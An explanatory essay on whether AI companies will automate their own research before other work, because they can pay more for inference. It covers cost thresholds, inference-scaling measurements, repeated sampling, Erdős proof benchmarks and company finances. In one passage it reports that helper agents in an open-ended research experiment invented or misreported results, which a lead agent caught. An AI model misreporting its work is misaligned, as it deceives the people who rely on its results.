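# Automating AI research early by running expensive models inside AI companies

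## The argument and the terms it needs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and increasingly use them to help build the next ones. Running a model on hard tasks can be very expensive, so AI may be able to complete some tasks only at a price most employers would refuse to pay. An AI company may have reason to pay that price for its own research. If it does, AI could take over AI research before it takes over equally difficult work elsewhere in the economy. Forecasters are interested in this possibility because it might speed up AI progress and because it would happen inside a few private firms.

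Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), looked at coding tasks that take a skilled software engineer an hour and a half, about the longest that OpenAI's model o3 could complete half the time. He used a cost chart by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It showed o3 costing about $350 for every hour of human work it replaced, while the engineer cost $120 an hour. One attempt by o3 therefore cost about $525, against $180 for the engineer, and half of the attempts failed. An employer who could hire the engineer would have no reason to use o3. But if an AI company had a large experiment waiting on the same code, had no engineer free to write it, and lost $5,000 for each day of delay, it would be worth paying $525 for an attempt, and paying again if the first one failed.

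The dollar figures are uncertain. Ord warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. Also, o3 is now an old model.

### Computing, agents and AI research

A company pays for two kinds of computing. *Training compute* is the computing it uses to produce a model, which it pays for once, however many people later use the model. *Inference compute*, which some growth models call runtime compute, is the computing it uses to run the finished model, which it pays for on every task. The $525 in the o3 case is all for inference. Inference costs more when the model reasons for longer, or when it makes many attempts and someone keeps the best.

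An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other coding tests limit spending to around $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks, so their scores don't measure what an agent could do with a larger budget.

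*AI research* is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides this work between the two main research jobs at an AI company. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, and look for bugs and efficiency gains. AI helped most with the engineering. A company could hand nearly all of its engineering to AI agents and still depend on people to choose what to try. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities in September 2026, although the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the list prices for outside customers.

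### Work as a set of tasks

Forecasters who model automation usually break work down into tasks. Machines take over a task once they can do it and the result is worth the price, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. METR (2026), in a catalogue of ways to compare agents with people, describes a version of this rule from Erol and colleagues. Let *C* be the cost of one attempt by a model and *R* the chance that it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a correct answer costs *C*/*R* on average, and a buyer should choose the model whenever that is less than the cost of a human expert. For o3, it is $525 divided by one half, or $1,050. This calculation somewhat understates the model's cost, because checking the answers also costs money, and a model that completes half of a set of tasks may fail on some of them however many times it tries.

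AI research can be divided into tasks in the same way. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. For the economy as a whole, Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means tasks that account for 20% of the pay for cognitive work. AI research accounts for a tiny share of that pay, so AI could do most AI research while still doing only a small share of the economy's tasks, if it were too expensive to use for other work. A percentage of tasks automated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to AI research or to the whole economy.

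### Four thresholds

The statement that AI "can do" a task may refer to any of these:

1. AI can do the task at some price.
2. AI can do it for less than an AI researcher costs.
3. AI can do it for less than a typical worker costs.
4. There is enough computing to replace everyone who does the task.

By Ord's figures, o3 could do the ninety-minute coding task, but not for less than a typical engineer. Whether it was cheaper than an AI researcher depends on what the researcher costs. At 2,000 working hours a year, o3's $350 an hour matches an employee who costs $700,000 a year, or $1.4 million if failed attempts are counted. The *price premium* is the ratio of what an AI company would pay for a completed task to what a typical employer would pay for an equally difficult one. If AI gets cheaper over time, a premium above one means that AI takes over the task in AI research first. The *head start*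 is the time between that point and when AI takes over equally difficult tasks in the wider economy.

A bill of several hundred dollars does not by itself put a task in that gap. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251 in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at $120 an hour comes to somewhere between $9,600 and $82,000. Any employer who wanted the program would buy it at that price. (The original code is public, so the model may have seen it in training.)

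Cheap success of this sort may even be the normal case, which is a real problem for the argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to compare the cost of the average successful AI run with the cost of a person doing the same task. For tasks at the limit of what each model could do half the time, the ratio had not risen across successive leading models. That limit also kept doubling about every three months when the analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost. Ord reads the METR chart as moderate evidence that hourly costs are climbing. Ord and Redwood could both be right, because Ord looks at the far end of each model's spending curve and Redwood looks at the runs that succeeded. But if most tasks go from impossible to cheap in one step, AI companies gain little from their willingness to pay. Redwood thinks heavier spending might still extend what models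 can do, on top of the existing trend.

A task with a continuous score has no single price, because the cost depends on how much improvement is wanted. METR (2026) priced AI research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents the same problem, starting from a March 2026 record. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no gain that survived rechecking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better. Across all the runs, agents were better value than human labour only up to a budget of between zero and about $3,000. An agent can therefore be cheaper than a researcher for roughly the first 1% of speed and more expensive after that. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain.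 Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and agents ran them wastefully.

Whether there is enough compute for everyone is a separate question from price, and Davidson uses two terms to distinguish them. AI can *readily perform* a task if it would be profitable to do the engineering and reorganise the work so that AI does the task, and if organisations could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. AI could *fully automate* the task only if there is also enough inference compute to replace everyone who does it. For example, if AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy, almost everyone would keep working.

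Davidson's measure of what AI can readily perform ignores the running cost, because he expects it to be low. A chip that rented for $1 an hour did about a hundred trillion operations a second. A standard estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so a brain's worth of computing cost roughly $10 an hour. On this assumption, AI is cheaper than the typical worker as soon as it can do the task at all, and the first three thresholds coincide. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may instead be very expensive to run, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful to track. The whole case for early automation inside AI companies depends on this possibility. The $10 figure covers one brain's worth of computing for one hour, and an agent that makes a hundred long attempts at a task may use far more.

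Replacing an AI company's own staff also takes much less computing power than replacing all the world's programmers. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, puts the workforce of each leading company in the single-digit thousands. A company could have enough chips to automate its own research many years before there were enough for everyone.

### The superhuman coder

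Some forecasts include a limit on computing in the milestone they predict. The best-known example accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI system that meets two conditions: an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent, on average, completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include having ideas or setting priorities.

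Together, that equals the coding output of 900 copies of the best engineer for every engineer on the staff, for a twentieth of the computing. Agents would be worth using long before they reached that level. Lifland and Jurkovic treat cost and speed as a separate gap, which opens once AI can do the company's coding at human cost and human speed. Their median estimates for crossing it are 6.9 and 6 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% ranges that start at one month and run to three or four years. A company could hand over its coding at any time in that gap, so a forecast date for the superhuman coder is a late date for the automation of coding. A later forecast by the same group, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses a milestone closer to the handover, an *Automated Coder* that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Its next milestone adds "research taste",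 the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

### Takeoff in capabilities and in economic impact

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human thinking work to AI that does all of it. Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow during takeoff from how fast its effects on the world grow. His main measure for capabilities is the time between AI that could fully automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could fully automate 100%. For economic impact, he measures how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%, compared with a recent rate of about 3%.

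Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay AI's economic effects for decades after the capabilities exist. Or adoption delays could shrink as AI improves, so that the effects arrive suddenly. Early automation of AI research would affect capabilities first. Models might improve very quickly inside a company while economic output grew at its usual rate, and Davidson notes that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

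### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Spending more on inference raises what a model can do.
2. AI companies will pay more for a completed task than other employers will.
3. AI research therefore passes to AI before equally difficult work elsewhere.
4. Handing over the research speeds up AI progress.
5. People outside the companies see it late.

Premises 1 to 3 together make up a claim about early automation. Faster progress and hidden progress are further claims. Any one of the premises can be false even if the others are true.

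Extra inference might help very little, as it did for the older models on NanoGPT. AI research could still be automated first, because AI companies' researchers know their models' strengths and often use new models before release, as Toner and colleagues point out. Or extra inference might work well, but the companies might decline to pay for it because they earn more by selling the same computing power to customers.

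The step to premise 3 can fail even if AI companies have the tools and the money. Long runs are most useful where an agent can cheaply test its own work, which is not the case in much of AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes trials with early-2026 models. On two big software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, they did between a few days and a little over a week of such work, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. If that pattern held, AI could take over ordinary software work with good tests before it took over the core of AI research, however much AI companies were willing to spend.

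AI could also take over research without changing the pace of progress much. Experiments need computing power no matter how fast someone writes the code, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. The workshop participants in Toner and colleagues' report disagreed about whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

According to the same report, a large acceleration could take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Ball worries instead that the public might miss an acceleration even with the products in front of them, because AI already improves faster than most people can follow. Disclosure by the companies would reduce secrecy but do much less about inattention. OpenAI's September 2026 figures are a voluntary disclosure of this kind.

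## How spending more on inference raises what a model can do

A company can get more from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, having several copies divide the task, or running many separate attempts and keeping the best. Each method raises the success rate on some tasks and barely changes it on others. Much of the difference depends on how easily a person or a program can tell a good result from a bad one.

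### Longer reasoning

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which average a little less than a word each, and customers pay by the token. A larger token budget lets a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. An agent can also use the budget to run code, read the error messages and revise. The extra tokens give the model more chances to find its own mistakes before it delivers a single result.

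The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how much extra inference compute improves what models can do in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models. Each of the six models made ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, it summarised the earlier part and continued.

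The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the highest level that evaluators usually allow to the limit in this test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
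| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for that kind of work. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely rose even with a budget 600 times larger. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help on tasks that give the model something to search, test or revise. That would fit the cybersecurity results, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens on tasks that required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text.

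Newer models also made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. The later models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, and did not consistently use fewer tokens. Each generation of models therefore achieves more with a given number of tokens, regardless of any fall in prices.

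Many runs stopped long before using up their budget. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of a model's runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because it kept giving essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would not have changed the result. On some benchmarks, feedback kept the model searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told that its earlier answers were wrong, and 9 points without that feedback.

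The scores are also generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because the models kept their correct answers there.

### Many agents on one task

A company can also have several agents work on the same task at once. One agent plans the work, divides it among the others, and combines their results. The company gets the result sooner, and no single agent has to keep track of the whole project.

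Adding more agents brings diminishing returns for two reasons. First, some steps have to wait for others. If a fifth of the work must happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast as one. Second, errors build up. If a project has ten parts and each agent gets its part right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time, unless someone checks the parts before joining them.

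There is little direct evidence on how much delegating to helper agents adds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, let their mathematics agent delegate to helpers, although the same arrangement had been no more accurate than a basic agent on an earlier set of open conjectures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. For now, the clearest benefit of dividing a task is speed, which may matter a good deal to an AI company racing its competitors.

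### Repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, each attempt covers the whole task. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the company buys *k* attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. At $5 an attempt, 100 attempts cost $500.

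If the company can check each attempt perfectly as it finishes, it can stop at the first success. That takes 1/*p* = 50 attempts on average, for an expected cost of $250. There is a 13% chance that the company has no success after 100 attempts, which cost $500, and it must budget for 149 attempts, or $745, to have a 95% chance of success. A second hundred attempts would add less than 12 percentage points to the 87% chance of success from the first hundred.

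Checking attempts also costs money. If each attempt costs *C* to make and *V* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is (*C* + *V*)/*p*. Suppose an attempt costs $5 to make and succeeds 2% of the time. If a program can test each attempt for a fraction of a cent, a success costs about $250 on average. If an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt, the average rises to $6,250, of which $6,000 pays for the engineer.

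A company with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. The ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which suggests that splitting the budget helps only if each run is still long enough to make progress.

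### When attempts fail for the same reason

The 87% figure holds only if the model has a 2% chance at every task. Suppose instead that it always fails at 90 out of 100 tasks and succeeds 20% of the time at each of the other ten. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at every task will solve only about ten. The solvable tasks cost about $25 each, and the company spends $500 on each of the other ninety before it gives up. It pays $45,250 in total for ten successes, or about $4,500 per success instead of $250.

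*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using an average success rate in the formula always overstates the result when the true rate differs from task to task. Extra attempts do little for easy tasks, which the model would have solved anyway, and nothing for tasks it can never solve. How fast the returns fall depends on how many tasks are nearly impossible for the model. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to describe this spread, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where *n* is the number of attempts and α is smaller when more of the tasks are nearly impossible. If α is 0.5, the company has to quadruple its attempts to halve the failures.

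Repeated attempts can solve far fewer problems than a model's average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model that solves the average problem in a set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding attempts from Gemma-7B, a model made by a different company, would not have helped much because it tends to fail on the same problems.

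### When nobody can tell which attempt is right

A correct answer among a hundred attempts is useful only if someone can find it. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct attempt exists, multiplied by the chance that the company picks it. More attempts raise the first factor but may leave the second unchanged or lower it.

If the check on the 2% model passes every correct attempt but also 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts, 20 correct ones and 49 wrong ones pass. The company spends about $72 on average to get an accepted answer, and that answer is correct only 29% of the time. Buying more attempts doesn't raise that percentage, but a check that passes only 1% of wrong attempts raises it to 67%. For hard tasks, a better check can be worth far more than a larger budget, because wrong attempts are so much more common than right ones.

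Without a check, the usual substitute is a vote among the attempts, but votes stop improving early. On the same mathematics set, at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts was correct on 98% of problems once it had made enough of them, while the majority answer was correct on about 43%. Bay and Yearick explain that as attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar result for a trained checker. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the checker picked a correct answer stayed at 38%.

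Asking other models to judge answers helps less than one might hope, since wrong answers that look right tend to fool all of them. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Most of these measurements come from small, older models, and a 2026 model would make and catch different mistakes. But the ceiling on accuracy is calculated the same way for any model whose check sometimes passes a wrong answer.

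### Erdős problems: more money with a near-perfect check

Mathematics offers the cleanest test of what more spending on inference achieves, because a program can check a formal proof. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of them, all conjectures still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing.

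Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, limiting each attempt to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra's success rate was 3%, so each solution cost about $10,000 when failed attempts are included.

Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent's set-up. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the total cost was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. That is about $44,000 per solution overall, and roughly $70,000 for each of the three extra solutions.

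The larger budgets don't fully account for the three extra problems, which had different histories. The recorded costs were also too low, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used a cheaper model's rates. The benchmark attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572.

- Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, during the benchmark run itself. It cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. Here the extra spending did the work, with no change of set-up.
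- Astra proved problem 548 for $363, in one of three attempts. The benchmark run had already spent more than that on the problem and failed. A fresh attempt or a different set-up made the difference, and a larger budget was unnecessary.
- Astra proved problem 571 for $617, also in one of three attempts. That is slightly more than the benchmark run spent on it, so a larger budget, another try or a changed set-up could each be the reason.

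Failures clustered by problem, as they did when the smaller models attempted mathematics. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but Epoch AI's 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had that chance of success regardless of the problem, the repeated-sampling formula would predict about 13 solved problems instead of five. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI chose which problems to repeat. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a similar pattern in an earlier database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, with a success rate of 1 to 2% and successes concentrated on the easier problems.

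The strict check also made each attempt harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly to prove a known result missing from the Lean library. Astra may have produced correct ideas that would have cost more than $300 to formalise.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Because those solutions weren't produced under Epoch AI's fixed budget, they can't be used to estimate how much an extra dollar of inference improves results.

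### Open-ended research: money without a check

Most research questions have no automatic checker like Lean. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is facing data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for running experiments, and full use of the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

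They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, and the conclusions went well beyond the evidence.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, supply credentials, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

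The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but problems began when those ideas failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent the remaining days defending a negative result. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

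Neither agent spent even half of its API credit, so the budget did not hold them back. Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a multi-agent mode, using software that forced the agent to keep spending by restarting it whenever it stopped early. The agent used the whole $3,000 in just over two days and still made many of the same mistakes. Longer reasoning did help up to a point, since pilot runs with reasoning switched off had produced papers so poor that the team never sent them to the authors.

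Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. $3,000 is a small sum for an AI company, which could pay for a hundred attempts at each question. But an expert would then have to find the good paper among them, and a careful review takes days. At two days each, reviewing a hundred papers would take most of a researcher's working year.

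### What money can buy in AI research

Heavy spending on inference is best suited to bug fixing, code optimisation and experiments with a measurable goal. A failing test shows that a bug is still there, a timer shows whether code has become faster, and a training run ends with a score. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes in their survey of earlier work. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. In another project, parallel agents found better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one.

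These tasks have limits too. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, which is the 5% problem again. Experiments also use computing power, so a company that can make a hundred attempts at a small training run may not be able to make as many at a large one.

Choosing what to investigate is much harder to improve by spending more on inference. Researchers have no score for whether a question is a good one, and they may not find out for months. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only problem solving, although finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Judging results is also hard to improve this way, because repeated sampling needs a way to check each attempt, and the judgement is that check. If AI reviewers became reliable enough to provide it, companies could pay for many attempts at open-ended research and train later models on the best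 ones. The reviewers in the Kirgis experiment were right to reject both papers, but they might have rejected good papers as well.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on steady improvement, AI companies can already buy much of the work they need by spending more on inference.

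## Why an AI company would pay more per task than other employers

Spending $2,500 on fifty attempts at a task could be a bargain for an AI company but a waste for an insurance office. The argument for early automation holds only if that difference is large and almost no employers other than AI companies would pay so much.

### The payment ceiling

The most an employer should pay for the computing that completes a task is

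wages saved + value of having the result sooner + value of what the employer learns − cost of checking − profit from the best other use of the computing

The employer might learn where the model fails, or collect records of successful work for training the next model. An AI company that runs the model on its own chips also gives up the chance to serve customers with them. An ordinary customer doesn't face this loss because it buys only the computing it needs.

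The price premium is then the most an AI company would pay for a task divided by the most a typical employer would pay. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. At invented wages of $500 an hour for a researcher and $50 an hour for an office worker, that time costs $4,000 or $400, so the premium is 10. If each of them has to spend an hour checking the result, the maximum prices fall to $3,500 and $350, and the premium is still 10. If the AI company also gains $2,000 from having the result a day sooner and the typical employer gains nothing, the premium rises to about 16.

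A premium of 10 can determine whether an agent is worth using. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, and a program can check the result, a success costs $2,500 on average. That is less than the $4,000 the task is worth to the AI company but more than the $400 it is worth to another employer, so only the AI company should use the agent. But if a researcher had to spend an hour checking each attempt, fifty attempts would take up $25,000 of researchers' time. Researchers' high pay raises the cost of checking as well as the value of the work, so the premium helps most with tasks that a program can check.

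### What a researcher's hour is worth

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $750 an hour, or $6,000 for an eight-hour task, not counting salary. Epoch AI assumes in *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy?* that a software engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. The table compares these and other hourly rates.

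| Worker | Source of the rate | Cost per hour | Eight-hour task | OpenAI's $6,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun contributor | METR | $150 | $1,200 | 5 |
| Software engineer | Ord | $120 | $960 | 6 |
| Software engineer | Epoch AI | $50 to $100 | $400 to $800 | 7.5 to 15 |
| Office worker | Assumed | $50 | $400 | 15 |

The office worker is the least fair comparison, because the premium applies to equally difficult tasks and much of an office worker's eight-hour day is spent on easier work than an AI researcher does. Engineers outside AI companies do more similar work, and comparing their pay with AI researchers' pay suggests a premium of somewhere between 5 and 15 times.

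Even that may be too high. The OpenAI average covers all staff, and if the company could hire an engineer for the task at $120 an hour, an agent would save it only that much. The full pay gap matters only when a company can't easily hire more people. Davidson (2023) notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that new talent may take years to contribute at the cutting edge, which would make staff shortages common.

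An employee's hour can also be worth more than the company pays for it. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, or about $3,300 per working hour, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Much of that revenue comes from chips and earlier work, so one more hour of research adds less than this. Actual spending is far below any of these ceilings. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of inference a day, roughly a tenth of the $6,000 ceiling.

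### The race with rivals

Competition gives AI companies a reason to pay for speed. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share sale, on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If so, finishing an important task a day sooner is worth more to the company than a day's wages.

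An AI company's spending on computing per employee is a rough guide to how much more it would pay per task. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That is about $50 million a day, or $10,000 per employee if it has roughly 5,000 employees, as its revenue figures imply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing in 2025 to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If Anthropic's split were the same, it would spend about $5,600 a day per employee on training and experiments, nearly as much as OpenAI pays an employee in stock each day. If a bug left one employee's share of that computing idle for a day, the most it would be worth paying to fix the bug would almost double.

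Chips seldom sit idle while one person finishes a task, though. A reader commenting on an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, wrote that research teams always queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully busy. Finishing a task early also gains little if something else is delaying the next model. The race therefore makes a company willing to pay much more for a few urgent tasks but only slightly more for the rest.

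### Models that nobody else can buy

An outside employer can't buy an unreleased model at any price, so the AI company that built it has a head start that doesn't depend on its willingness to pay more. The head start lasts until the company releases the model or a rival releases one as good.

An AI company has a reason to hold a model back if competitors could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI labs using Claude's answers this way. But holding a model back also means losing sales. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a news report on the prospectus. Davidson thinks companies may put improving their best AI ahead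 of selling it if that speeds up their research. He still expects them to sell the easiest uses, to make money and attract investment.

### Computing at cost, and the customers it could have served

An AI company doesn't pay the API price for its own models. For each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure. If only 44% of that spending went on serving customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, serving them cost about 24 cents per dollar of revenue. A task that costs customers $1,000 might cost Anthropic between $240 and $550. These numbers are rough because Anthropic and OpenAI may divide their computing differently.

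The discount disappears if customers would have bought the same computing. A company that turns away a $1,000 order to run its own agent gives up $1,000, the same amount an outside employer would have paid for the agent. Anthropic probably does have to choose between serving customers and running its own agents. It has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

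The revenue a company loses by using computing internally can be less than the list price for two reasons. First, demand varies by hour, and chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight cost little to use. Second, the company may have to lower its prices to sell more. If it must cut prices by 0.5% to sell 1% more, selling an extra $1,000 of computing at list price adds only about $500 in revenue. Internal use can therefore be cheaper than buying through the API, but the saving is smaller than it appears in the company's accounts.

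The ChinaTalk interview includes the claim that more computing for research means less for customers. The reader who commented on it objected that companies fix each research team's computing budget in advance. If that is right, an agent takes chips from another experiment in the short run, not from customers. But managers still set the budget, and they can't sell the computing they give to research.

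### Staff who build their own tools

AI researchers can adapt the tools they work with. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that AI companies know their own bottlenecks and can train models to deal with them. They can also record what their researchers do at the keyboard and train models to imitate it. Writing code from instructions, monitoring experiments and spotting odd results are good candidates for this training because they take up a lot of researchers' time and are relatively easy to turn into training data. An agent trained this way fails less often and needs less checking, so it is worth buying sooner.

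The same essay claims that AI companies have little reason yet to automate anything except AI research, unless doing so helps them raise capital or earn money. That exception is broad. Anthropic had $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it has strong reasons to make its models useful to customers. A coding agent that helps an AI researcher also helps an outside programmer once the company sells it, though an agent trained on one company's private code and experiments would be harder to use elsewhere.

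Davidson adds that AI companies face fewer barriers when they use AI in their own work. They don't have to market it to anyone, and he expects regulation to affect AI research less than the wider economy. A hospital may need approval before an agent can help diagnose patients, while an AI company can change how it debugs code in an afternoon. Having fewer barriers lets AI companies automate tasks sooner, but it doesn't raise the most they would pay per task. The advantage is smaller when compared with employers doing ordinary office work, much of which doesn't need special permission either.

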